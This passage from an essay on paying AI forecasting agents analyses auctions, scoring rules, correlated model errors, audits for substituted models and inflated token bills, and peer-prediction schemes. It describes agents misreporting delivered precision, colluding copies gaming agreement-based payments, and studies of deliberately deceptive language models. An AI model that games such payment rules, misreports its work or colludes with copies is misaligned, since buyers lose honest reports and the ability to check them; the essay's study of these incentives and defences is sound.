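A longer shortlist raises both the chance of success and the price, because the cheapest rejected bid is then higher. A buyer that shortlists four providers fails almost one time in three and still has to pay them. If the buyer knows nothing about the distribution of costs and maximum precisions, it can only shortlist all but one provider, which gives the best chance of success but also the highest expected payment.

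A single round was cheaper than any division into groups with the same chance of success. To shortlist four of the seven providers, the buyer could take the best two from a group of four and the best two from the remaining three. The average price would then be about 1.68, compared with 1.63 when all seven compete together. Papakonstantinou and colleagues prove that one round is always cheapest if costs are proportional to precision and both costs and maximum precisions come from uniform distributions.

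They also assume that a provider's cost is unrelated to its maximum precision, which is doubtful for AI agents. An operator that bids low may be running a small model that can't produce a very precise estimate at any price. If the four cheapest providers could each reach a precision of at most 0.4, a shortlist of those four could not reach a combined 1.7, and the buyer would find this out only after committing to pay them all.

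### When cost curves cross

The proofs of truthful bidding require every provider's cost curve to start at zero. They also require that neither the curves nor their slopes cross, so the provider that is cheapest at one precision is cheapest at every precision. Research by an AI agent often has a fixed cost, because the agent has to find and read sources before it can make even a rough estimate. An agent that answers from its model's memory avoids this cost but may have to pay more for each improvement in precision.

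Call the agent that answers from memory A, and let its cost be 2θ dollars. Agent B spends 50 cents on searching and then $1 per unit of precision, so its cost is 0.5 + θ. The curves cross at a precision of 0.5. If the buyer orders 0.4 in the single-provider auction, A bids 80 cents and B bids 90, so A wins and B's curve sets the payment. Under the logarithmic rule, A's expected profit is

0.9 + 0.4·ln(θ/0.4) − 2θ.

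Its derivative, 0.4/θ − 2, is zero at θ = 0.2. A therefore delivers half the precision the buyer ordered, reports it honestly and expects a profit of 22 cents. Delivering the full 0.4 would earn it only 10 cents. A stops at 0.2 because B's slope determines what A earns from extra precision, and A's costs rise twice as fast as B's.

Refusing any report below 0.4 makes things worse, because it leads A to misreport poor work that it would otherwise have reported honestly. A's most profitable choice is then to deliver a precision of 0.28 and claim 0.4, for an expected profit of 17 cents.

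Truthful bidding fails too. If B bids less than 80 cents, it wins the job with the payment scaled to A's cost curve. B then delivers a precision of 0.8 and expects a profit of about 5 cents, although its true cost at a precision of 0.4 is higher than A's. When the cost curves don't cross, such an underbid always loses money.

The several-provider mechanism can fail even more badly. If A is on the shortlist and B is the cheapest rejected bidder, the buyer offers A an expected payment of 50 cents plus $1 for each unit of the maximum precision A states. Each unit costs A $2, so A does best to state a maximum close to zero and collect about 50 cents for an almost worthless estimate.

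The buyer can reduce the problem by collecting the sources itself and giving every provider the same file. The providers then bid only on the analysis, which has a much smaller fixed cost. But the providers' cost curves may still cross if one uses a small model that is cheap for rough estimates and another uses a large model that is cheaper for exact ones. Papakonstantinou and colleagues state that no truthful mechanism is possible when cost curves cross, but their proof is only a counterexample to their own mechanism, so a different design might work, though they don't offer one.

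### When providers make the same mistakes

A buyer that adds up providers' precisions treats each one as a separate source of evidence. Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014), in *Elicitation for Aggregation*, measure an agent's confidence by the number of observations it has made. The buyer in their model tries to combine the reports as if it had made all the observations itself.

A buyer that sees one outcome of a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, can usually elicit both an agent's estimate and its confidence in that estimate. One outcome of a yes-or-no event isn't enough to do this. An agent that knows a coin is fair and one that knows nothing about the coin will both give heads a probability of 50%. Frongillo and colleagues show that a buyer that will see two flips can tell these agents apart by also asking for the probability that the flips match. The first agent would answer 50%,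 and the second would answer 67% if it considered every possible bias equally likely. For a one-off event such as an election, the buyer has to judge the agents' confidence in some other way, perhaps from their track records.

Frongillo and colleagues assume that the agents' observations are independent. AI agents' observations are not independent if the agents search the same web pages or run models trained on much the same text. Even if each agent reports its confidence honestly, the buyer will count the same evidence several times.

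If n estimates each have precision θ, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(nθ). The combined precision is therefore

nθ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Four providers, each with a precision of 0.5, have a combined precision of 2.0 if their errors are independent, which is a standard deviation of 0.71 degrees. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.6, the combined precision is 0.71, a standard deviation of 1.18 degrees. The buyer then pays for a precision of 2.0 and gets about a third of it, even though every report is honest. The scoring rule cannot correct this, because each provider's payment depends only on its own error.

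Hiring more providers would not help much, because the combined precision approaches a limit of θ/ρ as n increases. The limit in this example is 0.83, so a buyer that needed a precision of 1.7 could not get it even by hiring every provider in the market. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of AI judges.

Recent measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.6 between different models' errors is realistic. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million numerical estimates from 15 models whose weights anyone can download. The 529 questions were about quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and the researchers measured each error in powers of ten. The correlation between errors was 0.591 for different models and 0.906 for repeated runs of the same model.

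Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. Averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79% if the answers had independent errors and no shared bias. Instead, a model's answers to each question varied independently around a shared mistake, and averaging removed the variation but not the mistake. Letting the models debate their answers made them agree more closely without reducing the shared mistake.

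These results also undermine the simplest cost model, in which a provider gains precision by averaging independent estimates that each cost the same. With a correlation of 0.906 between runs, averaging thirty runs gives only about 1.1 times the precision of one run. Further runs add almost nothing, so using them to gain more precision becomes extremely expensive. A provider that wants more precision needs a better model or new evidence, and both may add fixed costs.

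*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a weaker correlation among stronger models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar models could raise this only to about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers.

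The table applies these correlations to providers with a precision of 0.5.

| Correlation between errors | Where it comes from | Precision of four providers | Limit for any number of providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumption of independent errors | 2.00 | none |
| 0.391 | Different models judging sentences (Kohli) | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| 0.591 | Different models estimating quantities (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.72 | 0.85 |
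| 0.906 | One model run repeatedly (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The table is only a rough guide, since neither task was forecasting. Fortuna and Bertalanič used models with at most 72 billion parameters and turned off their extended reasoning modes. Agents that do their own research might make more varied mistakes, or more similar ones if they all find the same news article.

More accurate models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random choices would give. In a larger set of 349 models and different questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different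 companies had built them.

Figures from two other studies don't belong in the formula for combined precision. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) studied actual forecasts, which makes it more relevant, and found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three older models on 568 Metaculus questions. But it measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which raises the correlation. If two agents forecast 50% on even-odds questions, plus or minus independent noise of about 10 percentage points, their errors on this measure would have a correlation of 0.96. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were worth only 1.6 independent evaluations, but its calculation also counts agreement on correct answers as dependence.

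Correlation also changes which providers are worth hiring. Suppose one provider's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree and another's have 2, with a correlation of 0.6. A buyer who assumes the errors are independent weights the providers by precision, at 80% and 20%, and expects the combined estimate to have a standard deviation of 0.89 degrees. It actually has 1.09, which is worse than the better provider alone. The weights that minimize the error give the weaker provider slightly less than zero, so the buyer should not have hired it. Similarly, in Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

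A buyer can estimate these correlations from past questions with known outcomes, then correct its weights and stop hiring providers that add nothing. The several-provider mechanism has no step for this. It forms the shortlist on cost alone, so the four cheapest operators may all be running the same cheap model. A buyer could require the shortlisted providers to use different models, but it would have to trust the operators to say which models they use.

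### Substituted models and inflated bills

An operator may advertise an expensive model and run a cheap one. It may also be deceived in the same way, because many operators rent access to models that other companies run. An operator that receives a weaker model than it paid for will overstate its precision in good faith and lose money when the outcome is known.

A buyer that pays based on the outcome doesn't need to know which model produced a forecast if it has scaled the payment correctly. The earlier logarithmic rule pays $1 on average for a precision of 1 and assumes that each unit of precision costs $1. If a small model can reach a precision of 0.5 for only 5 cents, while reaching 1 takes a large model and the full dollar, an operator that uses the small model and honestly reports 0.5 expects a payment of 31 cents and a profit of 26 cents, whereas using the large model would earn it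 no profit.

To stop this, the buyer has to scale the rule to $1.90 per unit, which is what the operator saves by stopping at 0.5. The shortcut then loses 37 cents on average. But the fine for an operator that does the full job and misses by 2 degrees also rises, from $2.00 to $4.70. The buyer needs to know how much an operator could save by using a cheaper model, and that saving changes whenever someone releases a better small model.

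Buyers who pay by the model name or by the amount of computing have to check directly which model ran or how much computing it used. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to detect, from outside the provider's systems, whether a different model has been substituted. It focuses on quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits and so cost less to run.

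Programs that try to recognise a model's writing style were about 50% accurate, no better than chance, at telling an original from its quantized version. A model's answer about its own identity revealed little more than its family name, and a hidden instruction could change that answer. Benchmark scores were almost the same, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scoring 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and its quantized version scoring 77.8%. A statistical comparison of many outputs worked on some models, but failed when the quantized version supplied only a fifth of the answers. A dishonest company could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

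The most sensitive test used log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it produced and can reveal even small changes to a model. However, log probabilities also vary with the hardware and software, many companies don't provide them, and the auditor needs its own copy of the model for comparison. Failing to detect a quantized model may not matter much to a buyer if that model's forecasts are nearly as good as the original's, but similar benchmark scores don't prove that they are.

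Newer tests do better when the buyer sees only the text of the answers. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can raise or lower the scores of a whole batch. The test adjusts for that shift, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. An audit takes 200 requests, less than 16 cents in API charges and a few minutes of computing.

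The company tried the test on 26 endpoints, or points of access to a model, that it had classified as honest, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. It then built artificial mixtures in which a cheaper model supplied 10% of the answers. The test detected at least 69% of these in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one of those, the test detected none of the substitutions at 10%, even with 400 requests, and only 7% when the old release supplied a quarter of the answers. Operators could easily make this substitution by not upgrading. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so an outside buyer can't use it on a model whose developer keeps them private.

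An audit meant to detect a change of model can also flag a change in reasoning effort. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a different underlying model in 78% of trials and a small change in the same model's temperature, a setting for how random its answers are, in 8%. It also flagged 61% of changes between minimal and high reasoning effort. The audit is supposed to ignore honest changes of settings, so by that standard this is a weakness. A forecast buyer would want to know about a cut in effort, since forecasting bots do better with more reasoning, but a flag would not tell the buyer whether the operator had changed the model or the effort.

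Auditors often have even less information. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) considers auditors who cannot choose the prompts or see the company's logs, and who must judge the model from summaries of its reasoning. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to leading models and audited 24 endpoints directly, comparing each endpoint's answers with the characteristic behaviour of known models. A match with a model other than the advertised one is evidence of substitution, not proof, and does not show whether the reseller intended to deceive.

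Special hardware could provide stronger evidence. Cai and colleagues tested a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can certify which program and model it is running. It reduced output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. A buyer can't impose this test without the cooperation of the company that runs the model, which has to install the hardware and publish enough information for others to check the certificate. The certificate would also cover only the model, so an operator could run the advertised model once, skip the promised research and still pass.

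AI companies can also overcharge when they bill by the token, the small unit of text by which they measure usage. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a company could inflate the number of hidden reasoning tokens, or the number of calls an agent makes to other services. It need not invent any tokens, because it can instruct the model to reason at unnecessary length. An audit would therefore have to establish, without seeing the reasoning, both that it took place and that it contributed to the answer. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, found that three existing audits would miss overcharges averaging 1,469% when the reasoning was hidden, and reaching about 51% even when the customer could read it.

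Signed receipts can prevent some simpler kinds of false billing. An agent may make many calls through an intermediary, which can bill twice for one call or bill for a call that belonged to another job. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the parties sign a record of each call as they pass it on, so that the customer can match every charge to a call it authorised. In tests with five models, the system ran at 94 to 107% of its normal speed and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request. The receipts let a buyer check which calls it is paying for, but not whether those calls were useful.

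## Paying on agreement with other providers when no outcome can be seen

A buyer who will never see an outcome can hire several agents and compare their reports. Suppose three agents test an online translation service, and only the company that runs it keeps the logs. If the agents test it honestly, a slow result for one makes a slow result for another more likely, because they are all measuring the same service. The buyer can therefore treat each report as a forecast of the other reports and pay for it using a strictly proper scoring rule.

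Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, call this method peer prediction. It covers many cases where a buyer cannot pay on the outcome. A product's quality may have no objective measure, or only its owners may know how often it breaks down. The outcome may also depend on the report. For example, an admissions committee member who can veto a student can always make a bad rating come true. The buyer could instead pay somebody to grade the reports, but the grader would also need a reason to work hard and be honest.

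### Scoring a report by what it predicts

The obvious rule pays an agent $1 for matching another agent's report. An example from Miller and colleagues, applied here to the translation service, shows why this fails. The service is equally likely to be good or poor. A test of a good service is fast 85% of the time and a test of a poor one 45% of the time, so 65% of all tests are fast. An agent that gets a slow result now thinks the service is probably poor, but it still sees a 54% chance that the next agent will get a fast result. It would earn 54 cents on average by reporting "fast" and 46 cents by truthfully reporting "slow".

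Under peer prediction, the agent still reports only its own result. The buyer works out what that result implies about the next agent's and scores the implied forecast. A report of "slow" becomes a forecast of 54% for "fast", and a report of "fast" becomes a forecast of 71%. With the logarithmic rule, an agent that got a slow result and says so has an expected score of

0.54·ln 0.54 + 0.46·ln 0.46 = −0.69.

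If it falsely reports "fast", its expected score is

0.54·ln 0.71 + 0.46·ln 0.29 = −0.75.

The agent now does better by reporting honestly, even though it expects most others to disagree with it. It doesn't have to do this arithmetic itself if it trusts the buyer to do it correctly.

The buyer can scale the scores to pay for effort, as it would if it could see the outcome. When the other agents are honest, an agent that runs the test scores 0.024 more on average than one that skips it and always reports "fast". If a test costs 5 cents, the buyer has to pay about $2.07 per unit of score to make testing worthwhile for the agent.

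The method has two weaknesses. First, the buyer must know the 50%, 85% and 45% figures, and the agents must share those beliefs. Second, honesty is not the only Nash equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for every agent to skip the test and report "fast", because no agent can do better by being the only one to change its report. Each agent then scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. At $2.07 per unit of score, each agent earns about 60 cents more and saves the cost of the test.

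### Asking the buyer to know less

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) gives a scoring method that does not require the buyer to know those figures. Each agent reports its own result and predicts what share of the other agents will report each result. A reported result scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions. In a large group, the score for a reported result is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares.

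This favours truthful reports because, as Neyman explains, an agent should expect others to underestimate how common its own view is. In the translation example, agents with slow results predict that 46% of the group will report "slow", while agents with fast results predict 29%. An agent with a slow result therefore expects "slow" to be more common than the group predicts on average. Its expected score is 0.15 for reporting "slow" and −0.19 for reporting "fast". The agents must still start from the same beliefs, but the buyer no longer needs to know them.

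Multi-task methods use many similar questions instead of a second report. The method in Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) rewards two agents for agreeing on the same question and subtracts how often their answers agree across different questions. In the translation example, honest agents agree 62.5% of the time about the same service and 54.5% of the time about two different services. If the buyer pays $1 when they agree about the same service and deducts $1 when they agree about different ones, honest agents earn an average of 8 cents. Agents that always report "fast" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. The buyer doesn't need to know any probabilities, only that honest answers to the same question tend to agree.

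Dasgupta and Ghosh's method works only for questions with two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues (2016) removed this limit by giving credit for any pair of answers that occur together more often than chance. For example, "slow" from one agent and "very slow" from another can count as agreement. The buyer needs to know only which pairs these are, and can learn that from the reports. Kong and Schoenebeck (2019) removed even that requirement by basing payment on an estimate of how much information one agent's reports give about another's. An agent that distorts its own results can only reduce that information. The estimate requires many questions of the same kind, so the method is better suited to a platform that rates thousands of services than to a buyer with one question about 2040.

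### Scoring an estimate against everyone else's

None of these methods obtains a numerical estimate and its precision, both of which a buyer needs to fuse several estimates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues designed a third mechanism that does. The buyer collects bids, forms a shortlist and asks for maximum precisions, as in their several-provider mechanism, and then scores each provider against the fused estimate of all the others. The buyer has to leave out the provider's own report, because the provider could otherwise claim a high precision, pull the fused value towards its own estimate and earn more.

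The scoring rule needs a correction. Write x for the true value. Provider i's estimate is x plus an error with variance 1/θi. The others' fused estimate is x plus an independent error with variance 1/θ−i, where θ−i is the sum of their precisions. The gap between the two estimates is the difference between two independent errors, so its variance is

1/θi + 1/θ−i.

To provider i, the others' fused value is centred on its own estimate, with a variance equal to its own variance plus that of the fused value. If three providers each have a precision of 1, this variance is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, which is a precision of 0.67. If the buyer scored reports as if the fused value were the true temperature, each provider would do best to claim a precision of 0.67 instead of 1. The buyer therefore lets the provider report its own precision, adds the others' variance to the provider's, and scores the resulting density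 at the fused value. The preprint sometimes writes the corrected precision as θi + θ−i, but its proof uses the sum of the variances.

To make the work worthwhile, the buyer again has to scale the rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score rises with the provider's own precision at the rate

θ−i / (2θi(θi + θ−i)).

With three precisions of 1, this rate is 1/3. If the cheapest rejected bid is $1.50 per unit, the scale α is 1.5 divided by 1/3, or 4.5. With β set so that an honest provider expects $1.50, the payment in dollars simplifies to

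3.75 − 1.5·d²,

where d is the gap in degrees between the provider's estimate and the others' fused estimate. Honest gaps have an average square of 1.5, so the expected payment is 3.75 − 2.25 = $1.50, exactly what the provider would expect if the buyer could see the temperature.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues prove that the expected payments are equal in general. They also compare the mechanism with a version of peer prediction that scores each provider against every other provider and averages the scores. The table shows all three methods applied to the example.

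| What the buyer scores against | Payment to each provider | Expected total for three honest providers | Standard deviation of that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | 3 − 1.5·(error)² | $4.50 | $3.67 |
| The others' fused estimate | 3.75 − 1.5·(gap)² | $4.50 | $6.75 |
| Each other provider in turn | 4.5 − 1.5·(average squared gap) | $4.50 | $9.00 |

Their simulations with seven providers follow the same pattern. Average payments were equal under all three methods, and payments varied least when the buyer could see the outcome. The two peer methods are identical with two providers. With more than two, payments varied much less under fused scoring, because one bad estimate has less effect once the buyer combines it with others.

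A buyer who cannot see the outcome pays no more on average than one who can, but only if everyone is honest. An honest provider still bears more risk when the outcome is unseen. In the example, it owes the buyer money about 20% of the time under fused scoring, compared with 16% when the buyer can see the temperature.

### Truth is only one equilibrium

Suppose the same three providers skip the research. Each reports 20 degrees and claims a precision of 1. Every gap is zero, so each receives $3.75 and has no costs. Honest work would have earned each of them $1.50 on average, before costs. The buyer pays $11.25 for three copies of a guess and believes it has an estimate with a precision of 3.

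If the buyer caps claimed precision at 1, repeating the guess is an equilibrium, because no provider gains by doing something else. If the other two report 20, a provider that does the research and reports 16 loses 1.5·4² = $24 of its payment. It loses this money even if its evidence is excellent, because the buyer can compare its report only with the other two. Without a cap, the problem gets worse, because a provider that claims a precision of 2 while the others claim 1 receives $9 for the same guess.

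The expected profit from guessing also gives providers a reason to bid untruthfully. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reuse their earlier proof that truthful bids are a dominant strategy, but that proof relies on providers delivering the precision they claim. A provider that expects the others to repeat 20 degrees will earn two and a half times the scaling cost for no work, so it has a reason to bid below its true cost to get on the shortlist.

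People who want to exploit payment for agreement have to coordinate on a number, and the buyer can make that difficult by keeping them apart. Copies of one language model may agree without communicating. If three operators give the same model similar prompts and let it answer from memory, they may all get nearly the same number, even if they don't know they are using the same model.

The correlations that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured give a rough idea of the size of this problem. Suppose a provider answers from memory, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and claims a precision of 1 when its true precision is 0.25. If three such answers have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the average squared gap is 1.5·σ²·(1 − ρ). With the correlation of 0.906 found between runs of one model, that gap is only 0.56. The average payment to each copy is then $2.90, almost twice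 what each of three honest providers with independent errors would get on average for careful work.

An honest provider that researches its answer to a precision of 1 owes the buyer an average of $3.47 when the other two providers are copies answering from memory. Its own error accounts for only $1.50 of the penalty, and the copies' shared mistake accounts for the rest. The payment rule charges the only provider that did any research, and would probably drive it out of the market.

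### Using more questions or different models

Multi-task scoring stops agents from profiting by giving the same answer to every question, but they can still profit from a shared shortcut that gives different answers to different questions. Suppose two agents report on the speed of translation services without testing them. Both recognise the same half of the brands, and they report "fast" for those and "slow" for the rest. Their reports on the same service always agree, and their reports on different services agree half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays each of them 50 cents, compared with 8 cents for honest testing.

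The theorems rule out this case by assuming that an agent has no information about a question except its own honest result. A language model usually has much more, including the service's name and whatever its training data contained about the service. Kong and Schoenebeck's method doesn't avoid the problem, because shared opinions about brands make one copy's reports very informative about another's. The buyer would have to hide the names to stop this shortcut, which is easier for delay tests than for questions about named companies.

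Choosing peers that run different models is more promising. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.591 between different models. At that correlation, the three answers from memory would each earn only 7 cents, so an operator would have a good reason to do the research. But this works only if unresearched answers are much worse than researched ones. If the unresearched answers have a standard deviation of 1.41 degrees instead of 2, they earn $1.91 each at the same correlation, still more than the $1.50 for three honest providers with independent errors. Diverse peers therefore help most on questions where research greatly improves the answer. The buyer must also verify which models the providers run.

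### A market that settles itself

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that orders reports so that no agent is scored against someone who knows less. Agents arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report a probability for a yes-or-no question. After each report, there is a fixed chance that the market ends. The market pays the last few agents a flat fee and pays everyone else using the final forecast in place of the outcome.

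An earlier agent is paid for moving the forecast closer to the final one. If the previous forecast was q, the agent reports r and the final forecast is z, its payment is

z·ln(r/q) + (1 − z)·ln[(1 − r)/(1 − q)].

An agent that raises the market's forecast from its starting value of 50% to 70% earns 0.17 units if the final forecast is 80%. An agent that repeats 50% earns nothing. If every agent repeats the starting forecast, the market pays only the flat fees, so uninformative agreement is no longer an easy way to profit.

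The final agent sees the earlier reports, so an agent could try to mislead it and then be paid for predicting its forecast. The market reduces this risk by placing other agents between each paid agent and the final one. If enough of them add independent evidence, a false report has little effect on the final forecast. Agents too close to the end receive a flat fee, so they have no incentive to mislead. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if the pool of informed agents and the number receiving the flat fee are both large enough.

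The proof assumes that the agents start with the same beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the true answer. Standard prediction markets need the same assumptions for a similar guarantee of honesty, but they still pay on a real outcome if the assumptions fail. In a self-resolving market, ten copies of an agent that have read the same mistaken article add no independent evidence, and the final copy will probably confirm the mistake.

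Agents can also collude deliberately. If one operator controls both an early agent and the final one, the early agent can move the forecast from 50% to 99% and the final agent can confirm it. The formula limits the damage, because the payments for successive moves add up to the payment for a single move from the starting forecast to the last paid one. From a start of 50%, the total cannot exceed 0.69 units, however many copies take part. Under fused scoring, by contrast, each added copy collects its own payment.

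There is little evidence on how well any of this works in practice. Srinivasan and colleagues contribute a design and a proof. They report that earlier tests of peer-based payment were limited, with mixed results that depended on details such as whether uninformative equilibria existed.

A market forecast also doesn't include the reasons behind it. *Evidence Markets* (2026) tries to collect those reasons while still letting traders trade on beliefs they cannot explain. Evidence gives the market more information when no outcome is available, but it also gives a provider a new way to influence whoever settles the question.

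### Keeping a report out of its own answer key

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies payment schemes in which a language model reads several reports, reaches a conclusion and then scores the reports against it. A provider's report should influence the conclusion, since that is why the buyer paid for it. But if the report also influences the answer used to score it, the provider can earn money by persuading the model. The solution is to use every report for the conclusion, but to score each provider against a separate answer built without that provider's report.

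Della Penna shows what this separation gains in a simple model. The answer depends on two hidden yes-or-no facts. For each fact, k providers observe it independently and are right with probability p. The buyer takes the majority view on each fact to reach its conclusion. A provider's report changes that conclusion only if the others on its fact are evenly split, and this becomes rare as k grows. If payments depend only on the shared conclusion and the true answer, the most that honesty can gain is

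L·C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)·[p(1 − p)]^((k−1)/2),

where L is the difference between the largest and smallest payment and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n.

The alternative is to pay a provider for matching the majority of the others who observed the same fact. A provider then gains (2p − 1)(2μ − 1) per dollar by being honest, where μ is the probability that this majority is right. The table gives both values for providers that are right 70% of the time.

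| Providers observing each fact | Most that honesty can gain with a shared conclusion | Gain from honesty when scored against the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 cents | 16 cents |
| 11 | 10 cents | 32 cents |
| 21 | 3 cents | 37 cents |

Scoring against the others is clearly better for a large group. The gain in the left-hand column is only an upper limit, so the table doesn't show that a shared conclusion is better for three providers. Both columns cover only the case where the other providers are honest and make independent mistakes.

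In practice, a provider's report is hard to keep completely out of its own score. The evaluator may read a summary the provider wrote, or the provider may influence which peers the buyer chooses. Della Penna measures this leakage by ε, the most that the provider can shift the probabilities of the answer used for payment. Leakage reduces the gain from honesty by at most 2Lε, and some payment rules lose that full amount. With 11 providers, payments between 0 and $1 and a leakage of 10 percentage points, honesty can lose up to 20 cents of its 32-cent gain. Larger payments don't fix this, because the reward for persuading the evaluator grows at the same rate as the reward for honesty.

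A buyer can estimate the leakage by replacing the provider's report with a randomly chosen substitute and running its evaluator again. Della Penna proves that this gives a reference whose leakage is at most twice the lowest any reference could achieve.

Fused scoring already leaves out the provider's own report, but it can still pay three guessers $3.75 each. The 11-provider example has the same weakness, because honest providers match the majority of the others about 66% of the time and so earn about 66 cents per dollar, while providers that all say "yes" earn the whole dollar. The separation protects a good payment rule from a biased evaluator, but the buyer still has to find a good rule, and Della Penna states that the separation doesn't solve collusion or correlated errors among peers.

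### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on free-form answers from language models. Their method uses a separate model, the expert, to measure how much one participant's answer helps to predict another's. Write A for the answer being scored and B for the other participant's answer. The score is

ln Pr(B | A) − ln Pr(B),

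where the expert supplies both probabilities. If reading A raises the expert's probability for B from 20% to 60%, A scores ln 3, or 1.10. If A misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 10%, it scores −0.69. The method averages these scores over all pairs of participants and needs no correct answers.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays more. This is stronger than Miller and colleagues' result. When starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the groups of participants and experts are large and come from the same population.

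The training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then generated new answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive, and scored them using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. Training Llama on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training it on the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model that graded answers directly.

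In other experiments, the researchers compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. Direct judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. The researchers suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one hurts it more. They found a similar pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, so the result doesn't depend entirely on instructing models to lie.

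The advantage of weak experts is less clear for individual pairs of models. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the pair. The highest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter expert scoring 1.5-billion-parameter participants, although a smaller expert scoring larger participants should work best. A buyer would have to test an expert on questions with known answers before relying on it.

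Detecting deception is also easier than measuring accuracy. Across individual answers, the best expert's scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with correctness, and the best direct judge's had 0.24. These figures are low partly because correctness takes only two values. Averaging by subject raised the correlation between scores and accuracy to 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The study didn't test forecasting, which needs both reasoning and knowledge of current events, so the mathematics result may not carry over.

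The researchers also varied the number of deceptive copies in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but two or three scored above them. A smaller, 360-million-parameter expert was more resistant to deception. On average, a copy still scored better by switching from deception to honesty, even when the other three were deceptive. But the theorems cover only one participant deceiving at a time, and the researchers describe collusion as an unsolved problem.

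The formula suggests that two copies could also cheat by including the same odd sentence in their answers. The expert would find the sentence hard to predict until it had seen one of the answers, and easy afterwards, so both scores would rise even though neither answer had become more informative. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the expert learns how the other participants behave, but the experts in these experiments were fixed models. A buyer could retrain the expert on recent answers so that it expects the sentence, but the copies could then switch to a new one.

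## Auditing a few reports and keeping reputations

Paying for agreement fails when providers share a mistake, because the buyer can only compare their reports with one another. The buyer can avoid this problem if it can check a few reports against the truth. In the translation example, only the company that runs the service keeps the logs, but the buyer could hire someone it trusts to test one service in twenty. If it picks those services at random and the providers can't tell which ones it will pick, each provider has to treat every report as one the buyer might audit.

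Honesty is then a dominant strategy, because a provider's payment depends only on its own report and the truth. Under fused scoring, three providers each received $3.75 after skipping the research, reporting 20 degrees and claiming a precision of 1. If the buyer instead uses the earlier formula, 2 + ln θ̂ − θ̂·e², and their guess has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, each provider loses $2 on average, however many others make the same guess.

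### Paying for a random sample

Let ε be the share of reports that the buyer audits, and S the score a report would earn if the buyer knew the truth. The buyer pays S/ε for an audited report and nothing for the others, so the expected payment for a report is

ε·(S/ε) + (1 − ε)·0 = S.

This is what the provider would expect if the buyer audited everything, so it has the same reasons to work hard and report honestly. But the payments vary more. Their variance rises to

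E[S²]/ε − (E[S])².

In the temperature example, an honest provider with a precision of 1 has an average score of 1 and an average squared score of 3.

| Share of reports audited | Each audited score multiplied by | Standard deviation of the payment | Payment after an audited error of 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $1.41 | −$2 |
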